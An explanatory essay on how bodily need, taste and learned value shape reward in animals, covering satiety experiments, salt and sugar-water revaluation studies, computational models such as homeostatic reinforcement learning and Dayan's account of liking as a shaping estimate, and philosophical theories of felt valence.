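People tire of a food sooner than a theory based on nutrients would suggest. Rolls and colleagues found that liking had changed 2 minutes after the meal, and *How flavour and appearance affect human feeding* reports no further change at 20 minutes. The same paper describes an experiment in which cyclamate, a sweetener without nutrients, reduced the pleasantness of sugar solutions nearly as much as glucose did. *Olfactory Sensory-Specific Satiety in Humans* (Rolls and Rolls, 1997) found that chewing a food for about as long as a meal lasts is enough to produce the effect. *Sensory-specific satiety is affected more by volume than by energy content* reports that doubling the energy in a liquid food without changing its volume did not make its pleasantness fall any further.

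Estimating nutrients from taste does not fully solve this problem. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the estimate determines the reward for each mouthful, but only what enters the body reduces the need. Cyclamate should therefore leave the animal as hungry as before, and the next sweet taste should be just as rewarding.

A defender of the model could suppose that the brain also forecasts its internal state, adding the expected nutrients to its estimate of h with each mouthful. Yoshida and colleagues point out that animals have to estimate their internal states in any case. Cyclamate would then make the forecast wrong, because its taste leads the brain to expect sugar. This extension is reasonable and would explain why people can feel full before they have digested much.

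A reduced need for food doesn't explain why the loss of pleasantness is so specific to the food eaten. Separate needs for protein, salt and sugar would help explain this for foods that differ in nutrients. But *How sensory properties of foods affect human feeding behavior* (1982) reports that after people ate chocolates of one colour, the taste of that colour became less pleasant than the taste of the others. The chocolates differed only in appearance, so nutrient needs can't explain the result. *Sensory specific satiety* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in patients with amnesia, so it doesn't require conscious memory of the meal. Some researchers attribute it to *habituation*, a decline in response to a repeated stimulus, which can also occur without eating.

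A theorist could add recent sensory exposure to the state that determines reward. The learned-estimate account would still hold, but the homeostatic theory would lose part of its appeal, which is that it derives rewards from measurable needs.

At the end of a meal, felt pleasantness also doesn't match the rewards in the worked example. The fourth bite has a reward of −4, but Berridge found that full rats showed fewer signs of liking and no increase in signs of disgust. Edmund Rolls likewise describes the taste of food eaten to satiety as neutral. Negative reward could discourage eating without making the food taste bad, but then reward and felt pleasantness would be different things, and ratings of pleasantness would be weaker evidence for the theory.

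### Eating beyond need

People often eat more than they need, especially when the food is varied or unusually tasty. In one study cited in *Sensory specific satiety*, people ate 60% more when a meal had four courses than when it had one. Sensory-specific satiety explains this result, because each new course is a food that the person has not yet tired of. If the reward of eating depended only on the need for energy, a new course would not restore it.

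For foods loaded with fat, sugar or salt, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, that does not depend on need:

r = D(h) − D(h + k) + T

If T is 6 in the earlier example, the first four bites give rewards of 26, 18, 10 and 2. The animal now takes the fourth bite and stops before the fifth, which would give −6. With this drive function, the bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by T/2k, which is 1.5 here, or making the brain underestimate its energy level by 1.5 units. An observer who sees only how much the animal eats could not tell whether the food is tastier, the set point is higher or the brain is underestimating its energy level.

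Evidence for the taste bonus, T, therefore has to come from the brain. Keramati and Gutkin point to experiments in which drugs that stimulate opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens increase intake of fatty food in particular, while opioid blockers make tasty food less pleasant to people. These results make it plausible that taste contributes separately to reward. But if T is real, reward is not just a fall in need, and the proof that maximising reward keeps the body near its set point no longer applies.

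The theory also doesn't apply to rewards that aren't tied to a regulated bodily variable. Keramati and Gutkin give social rewards and novelty as examples, and in 2014 they called extending the theory to such cases a key challenge. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues suggest combining homeostatic reward with *intrinsic motivation*, meaning internal rewards for exploring unfamiliar states or encountering prediction errors. Such a reward could lead a well-fed animal to investigate a new object, but it would have to come from something other than a fall in drive.

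## Must an animal taste an outcome in a new bodily state to know its worth?

Sometimes it must. Thirsty rats may show no preference for a lever that gives sugar water until they have drunk sugar water while thirsty. But rats that have never been short of salt approach a cue for it the first time they need salt. *Revaluation* is a change in how an animal treats an outcome, or a cue for it, after the animal's bodily state or the outcome's worth has changed. To find out whether revaluation requires new experience, experimenters test the animal without giving it the outcome, because the first taste could teach it the new value.

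### A cue for disgusting salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the cage walls, each with its own sound. Pressing the levers had no effect. One lever appeared just before a squirt of sugar solution into the rat's mouth, and another just before a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A third lever predicted nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

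After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe sodium shortage, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, they presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Most also licked their lips or paws, as rats do when they taste something they like. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

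Later that day, the rats received the salt solution after the lever again, and now they liked it, but the lever did not become any more attractive. Five days after the test, when their sodium levels had recovered, the rats saw the lever alone once more. It had lost most of its appeal, although they had not tasted the strong salt solution since the day they enjoyed it.

A single stored value for the lever cannot explain these results, because the rats approached the lever before any positive prediction error could have raised that value. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that the rats must have learned which taste the lever predicted, as well as how bad that taste was. Otherwise, a need for salt could not have changed their response to one lever without changing their response to the others.

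The rats' brains must have combined the predicted taste of salt with the body's current need. The prediction alone would not have been enough, because every memory the rats had of strong salt was unpleasant. Combining the two needn't involve elaborate planning. Dayan and Berridge suggest that a cue may partly activate the brain's sensory representation of the outcome, an idea that goes back to Pavlov. Pigeons, for example, peck a key differently when it predicts food than when it predicts water.

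The behaviour is hard to reconcile with Cone and colleagues' finding that dopamine did not respond to a salt cue until rats had often tasted the salt when they needed it. The experiments used different procedures, and approaching the cue may not depend on that dopamine signal. Verharen and colleagues found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens left the appetite for salt intact. But an appetite for salt differs from an attraction to a cue, so the conflict remains unresolved.

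### A lever for sugar water

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine got a very different result with actions that rats had learned. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes their design. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then tested the rats when they were thirsty instead of hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. Sugar water should now have been the better choice, but the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

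Other rats first received sugar water and pellets in a cage with no lever or chain, some while hungry and others while thirsty. All then learned to use the lever and chain while hungry, and took the test while thirsty. Rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain, but those that had drunk it only while hungry showed no preference. *Incentive learning* is learning what an outcome is worth in a bodily state by experiencing it in that state.

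The rats that preferred the lever had never earned sugar water while thirsty. They must have combined two things they had learned separately: that the lever gives sugar water, and that sugar water is good when they are thirsty. A stored policy can't explain the preference, because both groups had learned the lever and chain in the same way and differed only in their experience of the drink.

The result also depends on what the rats have drunk before the experiment. When Shipley and Colwill repeated the study in 1996 with more dilute sugar water, thirsty rats preferred the lever without any special experience. Dickinson and Balleine confirmed this and suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which every rat has drunk when thirsty, so the rats had probably done their incentive learning before the experiment began.

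Byrnes raises the same possibility for the salt experiment. Laboratory rats may occasionally run slightly low on sodium, and some of their ordinary food probably tastes slightly salty, so they could have learned that salty tastes are good when they need salt. Byrnes prefers another explanation, and this one requires the rats to generalise from faintly salty food to a much stronger solution that had disgusted them at least 50 times. But they had never tasted that solution when they needed salt, so they had no experience of the rule failing for it. Researchers could test this explanation by raising rats on a diet that keeps sodium steady and never tastes of salt.

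### Near and distant outcomes

The two experiments differ in procedure as well as taste. The salt lever appeared for eight seconds, and the squirt followed immediately. In the sugar-water experiment, the rat had to press the lever, walk to a tray and push open a flap before it could drink.

Balleine found in 1992 that a change in hunger immediately affected how often rats opened the flap to the food tray, but affected their lever pressing only after incentive learning, in which they ate the food in the new state. Without incentive learning, rats that had learned to press the lever for food when hungry still pressed it often when tested full, but they did not go to the tray. Rats that had learned when they were not hungry and were tested when hungry pressed slowly but went to the tray often.

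The flap may have smelled of food, which would give the rats information that the lever did not. But a more systematic study in 1995 also found that incentive learning mattered only slightly for actions with almost immediate outcomes and more for actions with distant ones. Dayan and Berridge describe a similar gradient for cues. If a light predicts food, making the food less attractive weakens the response to the light at once. If a tone predicts only the light, the response to the tone changes less.

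Dickinson once experienced the effect himself. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. He had already acquired an aversion to watermelon, but he still wanted it until he encountered it again.

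Distance is probably more important than the choice of salt or sugar water. Robinson and Berridge note that rats that have learned an action that earns salt may not choose it when they first need salt. In other experiments, salt-hungry rats do press a lever more, which seems to contradict this. Dickinson and Nicholas investigated this in 1983. In Byrnes's simplified version of their experiment, rats lived for a while with salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For half of them, pressing a lever opened the salt door, and the water door opened by itself. For the rest, the arrangement was reversed. The experimenters then made the rats salt-hungry, sealed the doors and disconnected the lever.

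The two groups of rats pressed the lever equally often, even though only one group had ever received salt from it. Rats that had tasted more salt water in the cage also pressed more. Byrnes thinks the cage itself made the rats expect salt, and that this expectation encouraged whatever they were about to do, which was sometimes to press the lever. So rats can press more after their needs change without having worked out anything about what the lever does.

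### Values that outlast a need

An animal may also keep acting on an outdated evaluation. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then pairs the food with illness to make it unattractive. A moderately trained rat will usually press less. Adams showed in 1982 that rats trained with very many repetitions may keep pressing as before.

The usual explanation is that pressing has become a habit. In Byrnes's version, the appeal of the food gradually transfers to the act of pressing, so the rat can find pressing attractive without thinking of the food. Dayan and Berridge offer another explanation, which they call *defocusing*. After long training, the rat may still expect an outcome, but only something vague like "tasty food", so an illness associated with one flavour would not spoil the expectation.

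Some evidence fits the idea that rats have only a vague expectation of the food. Holland found in 2004 that after extended training, a cue for a spoiled food still made rats work harder at the action that had earned it, although they put their heads into the food dish less often. If the rats' expectations are vague, information about that whole class of food should still reduce their efforts, whereas a pure habit should not respond to it. Until an experiment distinguishes vague expectations from habit, persistent pressing is weak evidence for a stored value.

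Better evidence comes from animals that learn about similar rewards in different bodily states. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) describes an experiment by Aw and colleagues with 11 fish in a Y-shaped maze. The fish found food in one arm when they were hungry and in the other when they were nearly full. Only one arm was open at a time during training, which took about 65 trials on average. When both arms were then opened, the fish preferred the one where they had fed while hungry, whether they were now hungry or nearly full. Other researchers have studied how past need affects later preferences in starlings and locusts.

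A fish was equally hungry whichever arm it chose, so its preference must have come from past experience. A simple explanation is that food is more rewarding to a hungry fish, and that the value it learns for the arm where it ate while hungry stays high after the hunger has gone.

The result could have other explanations, such as a fish learning faster when it is hungry or developing a stronger habit of entering one arm. The experiment shows that past need has a lasting effect, but it doesn't establish that the fish learned a value.

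### How state could change a stored value

The first of the formal models is based on an older theory of motivation, which *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces to two psychologists. In the 1970s, Dalbir Bindra proposed that cues take on some of the appeal of the rewards they predict. In the 1980s, Frederick Toates added that this appeal depends on the animal's current bodily state.

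Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned the theory into a formula. Their model takes the value that an animal has learned for a cue and adjusts it by a factor, κ (kappa), which represents how the relevant bodily state has changed since training. If nothing has changed, κ is 1 and the cue's pull equals its learned value. In one form of the model, κ multiplies the learned reward. This can make food more or less attractive but can't turn disgust into attraction, because κ is always positive. In the other form, the model adds the logarithm of κ:

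motivational pull = learned value + log κ

If the salt lever has a learned value of −1 and κ rises to 20, log κ is about 3 and the pull becomes about +2. The learned value is still −1, so the rats should avoid the lever again once their need has passed, as they largely did. Zhang and colleagues also use this difference between pull and learned value to explain addiction. A drug can change the brain's state so that a person strongly wants it without expecting to enjoy it.

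The formula does not explain how the brain knows that a shortage of salt should change the value of this particular lever, since a learned value of −1 could come from salt or from an electric shock. Van Swieten and Bogacz also object that the theorist has to use one form of the model for some results and the other form for salt. The model describes how strongly cues attract an animal, so it does not explain why rats need incentive learning before they press a lever for sugar water.

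Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, solve the problem of identifying the right cue by giving the brain several value functions, one for each type of reward. Each learns from its own prediction error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

The brain then weights each value by the current need for that type of reward, m, and adds them:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

The value for salt is an estimate of how much salt is coming, and the weight determines whether that is good or bad. Suppose the weight for salt is −1 normally and +2 when the rat is short of salt, while the weight for sugar is always 1.

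| Lever | Salt value | Sugar value | Total in normal conditions | Total when short of salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1 | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Sugar | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the response to the salt lever changes, and the rat doesn't have to relearn anything. Millidge and colleagues also found some support in a very small sample of earlier recordings from one monkey. Of 19 dopamine neurons, 7 responded differently to predicted value depending on whether the reward was juice or banana, as they might if different neurons carried errors for different rewards.

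The model works only if the brain has a separate value for salt before the animal has ever needed it. Millidge and colleagues assume that evolution has provided one, which is reasonable because salt is so important to survival. But water is at least as important, so the same should be true of water. Dickinson and Balleine's rats, which learned to use a lever while hungry, should then also have learned how much water it gives and preferred that lever as soon as they were thirsty, but they did not.

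To explain the experiment with fish, Millidge and colleagues let need affect learning too, by multiplying each prediction error by m. Rats that aren't thirsty would then learn little about water, which could explain why they later ignore the lever. But the rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty also learned about the lever while hungry. By this account, they too should have learned little about how much water it gives, yet they preferred the lever. The model seems to need a way to combine "the lever gives sugar water" with "sugar water is good when thirsty" when the rat chooses.

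This change also causes trouble with salt. If a rat expects no salt and receives one unit, the error is +1. Multiplying the error by a weight of −1 makes it −1, so the rat's estimate of how much salt is coming would fall when it should rise.

van Swieten and Bogacz avoid this problem because need enters their learning rule twice. In the simple version of their model, the worth of an outcome is need multiplied by its size, and the prediction error is m(r − V). The change in the estimate is

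αm²(r − V)

Suppose m is 2 when a fish is hungry and 0.2 when it is nearly full, α is 0.1, and each meal has a size of 1. After ten meals in each arm, the estimate is 0.99 for the arm where the fish fed when hungry and 0.04 for the arm where it fed when nearly full. Current need multiplies both estimates by the same amount, so the fish prefers the first arm in either state. With enough further training, both estimates approach 1 and the preference should disappear. If hunger had instead made the meals more rewarding and the fish had stored that higher reward, extra training would not remove the preference.

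The fuller version also includes a penalty for taking in too much, so an outcome is worth mr − r²/2. For salt of size 2, this gives −1.6 when m is 0.2 and +2 when m is 2, so the same salt can be bad in one state and good in another. In simulations, animals that had learned about a salt cue while in sodium balance turned towards it when they became depleted. But the model estimated benefits and penalties accurately only if need varied during training. Robinson and Berridge's rats had tasted the salt in only one state, and it's doubtful whether the model could reverse such strong disgust.

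### Byrnes's two routes

Byrnes explains the salt cue and the sugar-water lever by different mechanisms. For the lever, he uses the learned valence guess in his circuit. The predictor receives thirst as part of its context, so a rat that drinks sugar water when thirsty can learn that thoughts of sugar water are good in that state. When it is thirsty again and thinks of pressing the lever for sugar water, the predictor gives the thought a high value. A rat that has never drunk sugar water when thirsty cannot have learned this.

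In the second route, the brain predicts bodily reactions, such as salivating at salt, and innate circuits respond to these predictions according to what the body needs. Byrnes thinks that valence guesses extend much further ahead than these short-lived predictions, which would explain why a full rat presses the lever but doesn't open the flap. The old valence guess would control what the rat does at the lever, until the rat gets near the food and the innate circuits receive a prediction of eating, which they reject.

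Byrnes's proposal covers the widest range of results, including those from the fish if a valence guess learned during hunger carries over to other states. But he has not expressed it as a quantitative model, and because he allows that predictions of different tastes may fade at different rates, he could attribute a surprising result to either the distance or the taste. A stricter test would vary both in one experiment, with salt and sugar water each available immediately in some trials and after several steps in others.

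### What a lag shows about stored values

An immediate change in behaviour is compatible with the brain having learned estimates. The salt rats relied on having learned that one lever came before a salty taste, but they apparently did not have to learn that salt is good when the body lacks it. If that evaluation is innate, it resembles a reward function, except that the brain can apply it to a predicted taste. This is a problem for a theory in which reward can affect a cue only by slowly retraining a single stored value. The learned-estimate account can accommodate it by letting innate circuits respond to predictions, as in Byrnes's circuit.

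The salt result also fits part of the strong context-only account, because the rats' present need immediately determined their preference. But the rats had never experienced salt relieving a shortage, so they could not have learned that it would help. A defender of the account would have to accept that rats evaluate salt innately, and show that this evaluation guides the present choice without training later ones.

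A lag is better evidence for a stored estimate. However, rats that drink sugar water while thirsty may learn only that it relieves thirst, which the strong context-only account allows. An experimenter could test this by letting thirsty rats taste the drink, then draining it from their stomachs before it relieved their thirst. If the rats later preferred the lever, they would probably have learned from the taste itself.

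Balleine's full rats are harder for the strong account to explain. If the brain formed one fresh preference for food from its present needs, a rat too full to visit the tray should also have had no reason to press the lever. Yet the same full rat pressed the lever as though the food was worth having, and did not visit the tray. Its pressing must have drawn on something it had stored while it was hungry. A habit built by practice could explain why the rat kept pressing, but not why incentive learning changed the pressing. A stored estimate of the food's worth explains both.

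## Is pleasure a reward, or an early estimate of value?

Peter Dayan proposes that pleasure is a provisional estimate of an outcome's worth, which later signals from the body can cancel. His reasons are that animals sometimes work for things they don't seem to enjoy, and that a sweet taste gives pleasure well before the food has done the body any good. Both count against pleasure being the brain's reward signal itself, although it is an obvious candidate because it follows an outcome at once and people can't simply decide what to enjoy.

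### Liking and wanting

Kent Berridge has argued for decades that liking and wanting depend on different brain systems. He measures liking from the faces animals make when a solution flows into their mouths, as he did with full rats. Human infants make similar faces. The animal does nothing to obtain the solution, so its face can show liking even if it does not want more.

Changes in dopamine affect wanting much more than liking. In 1998, Berridge and Terry Robinson reported that rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the striatum would no longer feed themselves, yet showed the usual signs of liking when sugar was put in their mouths. *Putting desire on a budget* describes experiments by John Salamone and colleagues in which changing dopamine altered how hard animals would work for the food they preferred, but not which food they preferred when food was free.

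Opioid drugs can increase liking, but apparently only when they act on a few small brain areas that Berridge calls hedonic hotspots. Elsewhere, they seem to increase only wanting. Liking can also survive when wanting disappears. In *Valence*, the philosopher Luca Barlassina cites experiments on rats with damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe. The rats' faces still showed pleasure at the taste of salt, but they refused to drink solutions containing more than 0.2% salt.

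These faces alone do not prove that an animal feels pleasure. In 1978, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren found that rats make much the same faces after surgery that disconnects the forebrain from the brainstem. Partly for this reason, Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks. But the faces are more than fixed reflexes, since full rats show fewer signs of liking sugar, and rats short of sodium start to show signs of liking strong salt.

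Edmund Rolls doubts that liking and wanting are normally separate. In *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, he argues that genes specify certain outcomes as goals, and that this same specification makes an animal both work for those outcomes and enjoy them. He defines liking by ratings of pleasantness, not by facial reactions. An example in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* shows how the two could differ just because they occur at different times. If someone has a 50% chance of getting fruit juice worth 1, the offer has a motivational value of 0.5 beforehand, but the juice is worth 1 when it arrives. This could explain many everyday differences between wanting and liking, but not why rats without dopamine make no effort to get sugar that they still appear to like.

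### Liking as a loan

Dayan starts from a problem of timing. Food is valuable mainly for its nutrients, but digestion takes so long that the brain can't easily tell which action deserves the credit. Taste is available immediately and is usually a good guide to nutrition. He suggests that the brain uses it to make a guess, φ (phi), about the nutrients on their way, and that liking is the change in this guess. With no discounting, the prediction error becomes

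δ = r + φ(s′) − φ(s) + V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the food's nutritional worth, which the brain learns from the gut. Suppose an animal that expects nothing finds a sweet morsel worth 1. At the first taste, φ rises from 0 to 1 and produces an error of +1, which strengthens whatever the animal did to get the morsel. When the nutrients register, r is 1 and φ falls back to 0, so the reward and the drop in φ cancel and the error is 0. Dayan compares liking to a loan that the brain must later repay. Since φ is a shaping term, it can speed up learning but can't change which food is best in the long run.

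In one of Dayan's simulations, an animal finds a morsel on 30% of its visits to a place, and the nutrients register about ten steps later. The place is therefore worth 0.3. Without liking, the animal learns this value slowly, because the value has to be passed back from digestion one step at a time. The animal learns it much sooner if liking provides a perfect guess of the morsel's value when it is found.

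A perfect guess has to last until the nutrients register, which would be hard for a taste system to sustain. Dayan also simulated a guess that faded steadily after the first taste, with the nutrients arriving over five steps. The place's value rose quickly, dipped at around 200 to 400 trials, and then recovered. The dip occurred because every small drop in the guess produced a negative prediction error. Real animals also have trouble linking tastes to nutrients, and they often credit the wrong pellet when given nutritious and non-nutritious pellets less than two minutes apart. Dayan suggests looking for activity in the brain's pleasure areas that lasts from the first taste until digestion. Dopamine recordings might not reveal it, because a steady guess produces no prediction error.

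### Three flavours

Dayan's main simulation separates taste from nutrition. One flavour is nutritious but not sweet (φ = 0, r = 2), another is sweet but not nutritious (φ = 2, r = 0), and a third is moderately both (φ = 1, r = 1). The learning rate is 0.4. A simplified calculation with the same numbers, but only one step between taste and digestion, shows how the animal's learned value for the sight of each food would change:

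| Meals so far | Nutritious, not sweet | Sweet, not nutritious | Moderately both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

The animal at first prefers the sweet flavour without nutrients, because its taste produces an error of +2. But when no nutrients follow, φ falls from 2 to 0 and the error is −2. The animal gradually learns to expect this negative error after the taste, which cancels the taste's initial appeal. The nutritious flavour gains value slowly and ends up with the highest value. The moderate flavour is learned quickly and needs no correction, because its taste predicts its nutrition exactly.

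In 2022, Dayan wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had run this experiment. The sweet flavour without nutrients would be the most informative of the three. In Byrnes's circuit, the hedonic signal moves the valence guess towards its own value, so a sweetener should stay attractive for as long as the animal enjoys the taste. In Dayan's model, the animal should eventually stop choosing it, even if its facial expressions still show that it likes the taste.

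The evidence is mixed. *Parallels and Overlap*, a review of how bodily needs affect dopamine, reports that animals prefer saccharin to water, although they prefer equally sweet sucrose much more strongly. If animals keep preferring saccharin however often they have it, sweetness must bring some reward that digestion doesn't cancel. A defender of Dayan could reply that the animals may mistakenly credit saccharin with nutrients from their ordinary meals. An experimenter could test this by giving saccharin many hours away from any food.

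Dayan cites evidence that people overeat because of signals from the gut rather than the pleasures of sweet and fatty food. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a 2026 review, instead treats tastiness as a partly independent cause of eating, sometimes with its strongest effects when people are already full. If that is right, at least some of the appeal of taste is more than an early estimate of the food's value.

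### Nutrients that bypass the mouth

Researchers can separate taste from nutrition by letting an animal lick one solution while they pump another into its stomach. In *Separate Circuitries Encode the Hedonic and Nutritional Values of Sugar*, Tellez, Han and colleagues (2016) gave mice sucralose, a sweetener without calories, and each mouse's licks triggered the infusions. In some sessions, the researchers added a bitter compound to make the sucralose taste unpleasant. In others, they infused L-glucose, a mirror-image form of glucose that the body can't use for energy.

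| Taste in the mouth | Infusion into the stomach | Dopamine in the ventral striatum | Dopamine in the dorsal striatum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | Sucralose | Rises | No rise |
| Sweet | Glucose | Rises | Rises |
| Sweet and bitter | Glucose | No rise | Rises |
| Sweet | L-glucose | Rises | No rise |

Dopamine in the ventral striatum varied with the taste, and dopamine in the dorsal striatum varied with the usable energy. Sucralose affected dopamine before any nutrients arrived, as Dayan's theory predicts. But his formula adds taste and nutrition into one prediction error. If every part of the striatum received that error, glucose in the stomach should have increased dopamine in the ventral striatum even when the drink was bitter. To explain these results, his theory needs at least two teaching signals, or one signal that combines taste and nutrition in different proportions for different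 areas.

The researchers also tested whether nutrition could overcome taste. Mice first chose between a sweet drink and one that was both sweet and bitter, and they preferred the sweet one. In later sessions, they received sucralose in the stomach when they drank the sweet one and glucose when they drank the bitter one. When they chose again, most had shifted markedly towards the bitter drink. This is close to the reversal in Dayan's simulation, although neither drink matches his flavours exactly.

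Mice did not make this shift if they had lost the neurons with D1 dopamine receptors in the dorsal striatum, but they still made it if they had lost those in the ventral striatum. When Tellez and colleagues used light to activate the dorsal neurons, mice drank the bitter solution as readily as the sweet one, even without glucose. Activating the ventral neurons made them drink more of the sweet solution but did not overcome the bitterness. Yet mice poked their noses into a hole equally readily to stimulate either group, so both groups can make a mouse repeat an action.

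Other experiments show that nutrition can train preferences without pleasure from taste. Mice that cannot taste sweetness still come to prefer sucrose, though *Parallels and Overlap* notes that they take longer, as we would expect from Dayan's nutritious but tasteless flavour. *Sugar addiction* describes an experiment by Domingos and colleagues on neurons in the hypothalamus that respond to glucose. Mice normally prefer sucrose to sucralose, but those without these neurons do not. When the researchers activated the neurons while mice drank sucralose, the mice came to prefer sucralose to sucrose, evidently because the artificial nutrition signal made sucralose seem worth having.

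The nutrition signal is also an imperfect measure of energy. Fructose contains energy and can taste sweeter than glucose, but according to *Dietary sugars*, taste-impaired mice learned to prefer glucose but not fructose. The brain can learn only from what the body detects, so the r in Dayan's formula must itself be a proxy for the food's true worth.

### From the gut to dopamine

The vagus nerve carries much of the information from the gut to the brain, but researchers disagree about the route. In *A Neural Circuit for Gut-Induced Reward*, Han, Tellez and colleagues (2018) used light to activate gut-connected vagal sensory neurons in mice. Activating those on the right side released dopamine from the substantia nigra, whose dopamine neurons project mainly to the dorsal striatum. Mice worked to stimulate the right-side vagal neurons and came to prefer flavours and places paired with the stimulation.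 Activating the neurons on the left had none of these effects.

Fernandes and colleagues (2020) instead traced much of the difference between sucrose and sucralose to the left side of the nerve. This pathway led to dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, which project mainly to the ventral striatum. Activating the pathway could keep mice working vigorously. The two groups disagree about both the side of the nerve and the dopamine neurons involved, and Dayan considers the question unsettled. Both results support a pathway by which the gut can train preferences, but they don't show whether it trains one value or several.

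The learned preferences also needn't make a flavour more pleasant. In 2003, Myers and Sclafani paired bitter and sour flavours with infusions of glucose into the stomach. Rats came to accept and prefer the flavours, but their facial reactions didn't change. Sickness changes liking much more, and a single bout after a meal can make a food disgusting. Dayan's guess, φ, is therefore partly learned, but good nutrition seems to change wanting far more than liking. That is a reason to keep liking separate from the value function, V, even if both are estimates of the same thing.

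### Could there be no reward at all?

In most of Dayan's essay, liking is an estimate and nutrition is the reward that corrects it. Towards the end, he suggests there may be no external reward, so r is always 0. Evolution would instead have given animals a second potential, Φ, which estimates something like expected lifetime from internal state. A meal raises the estimate and an injury lowers it, and these changes would replace reward.

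Taken literally, the suggestion has a problem that Dayan doesn't discuss, but which follows from the shaping theorem. Suppose Φ is an animal's expected remaining lifetime in years, starting at 10 and falling to 0 at death. There is no discounting, as in Dayan's formula. One animal eats well, and its prospects go from 10 to 12, then to 6, and eventually to 0. Its total is

(12 − 10) + (6 − 12) + (0 − 6) = −10

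Another animal stops eating, and its prospects fall straight from 10 to 0, so its total is also −10. Any gain in expected lifetime disappears by the time of death, so every policy gets the same total. Discounting alone doesn't change this, because the exact discounted shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), still gives every policy a total of minus the value of Φ at the starting state.

Such an animal might behave sensibly at first, because early meals would produce positive errors and strengthen the habit of eating. But V would approach −Φ, just as the sweet flavour without nutrients came to predict the disappointment that followed it. After that, neither eating nor starving would produce an error. Any remaining preference for food would be left over from early learning, and nothing would maintain it.

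Something else must therefore rank the animal's options. One solution, used in homeostatic theory, is to reward the change in Φ without the factor γ, while the animal still discounts the future. The discounting then leaves a steady punishment for being away from the set point, and this punishment ranks the options. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) proves that the same holds in continuous time.

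Another solution is a limited horizon. An animal that counts only the changes between now and tonight receives a total reward of tonight's Φ minus the present Φ, so it prefers actions that leave it in good condition tonight. Either way, part of the inherited estimate is not cancelled out. That part acts as a reward, because it gives the learning system a standard, not produced by V, for judging outcomes.

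In *When will's wont wants wanting*, a commentary on willpower, Dayan (2021) describes liking as a hint that helps an animal learn and wanting as "the true currency for choice". But he doesn't explain what would rank outcomes if the signals behind wanting were also shaping terms.

The suggestion is more convincing as a claim about where rewards come from. Natural selection can revise an inherited estimate of an animal's survival prospects over many generations, because animals with bad estimates leave fewer offspring. A single animal never finds out its true expected lifetime, so its brain can't correct the estimate this way. The same signal could therefore be an estimate of survival and also serve as a reward when the brain learns.

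### Is felt pleasure a command?

Dayan's theory explains what liking could do for an animal. Philosophers also ask what makes an experience feel good or bad. According to *evaluativism*, which Peter Carruthers and David Bain have defended, the taste of a cookie feels pleasant because it represents the cookie as good, and a backache feels unpleasant because it represents the state of the back as bad. This is the philosophical view closest to Dayan's, because such a representation, like an estimate, can be wrong.

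Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward argue that felt valence is a command. On their view, a pleasant experience has the content "More of me!" and an unpleasant one "Less of me!" The command is about the experience itself, and the person's decision-making system works out how to obey it, perhaps by taking another bite of a cookie. Such a command isn't an estimate, because it can't be true or false. It also isn't a reward in the reinforcement learning sense, because it directs what a person does now and need not train what they do later.

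One of Barlassina's arguments concerns someone who rushes to drink milk after eating a hot pepper, even though they know their mouth is unharmed. If the burning felt bad only because it represented damage, he argues, this knowledge should stop them. The argument is weak, because knowing that a perception is wrong often doesn't change it. Two lines in a visual illusion can still look unequal after someone has measured them, and a mouth could likewise seem damaged to someone who knows it is fine.

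Moods are a better case for the command view. A person can wake up miserable without the misery seeming to be about anything, so it's hard to say what it represents as bad. Pain also makes people want the pain itself to stop, not only the injury to heal. A command directed at the experience explains this easily, while evaluating a twisted ankle as bad seems to give a person a reason only to treat the ankle.

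Bain's main objection is that commands don't provide reasons. If someone shouts "Sit down!", the shout alone doesn't show that there is any point in sitting. Pain does seem to give a person a good reason to act, and evaluativists can explain this by saying that pain presents something as bad. Barlassina could answer that the unpleasantness of pain is reason enough to want it to stop. But on his view, the unpleasantness consists in issuing the command, so he would still have to explain why this command gives a reason to act when others don't.

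The command view is also difficult to test on animals. The rats with damage to the amygdala seemed to enjoy salt but refused to drink it. Barlassina cites them as evidence against a rival theory, which says that pleasure commands "More salt!" On his own theory, their pleasure still commands more of the taste, but the damage makes their decision-making system reject salt. That may be true, but if a command can be blocked before it affects behaviour, whether a rat drinks is not strong evidence of whether there was a command.

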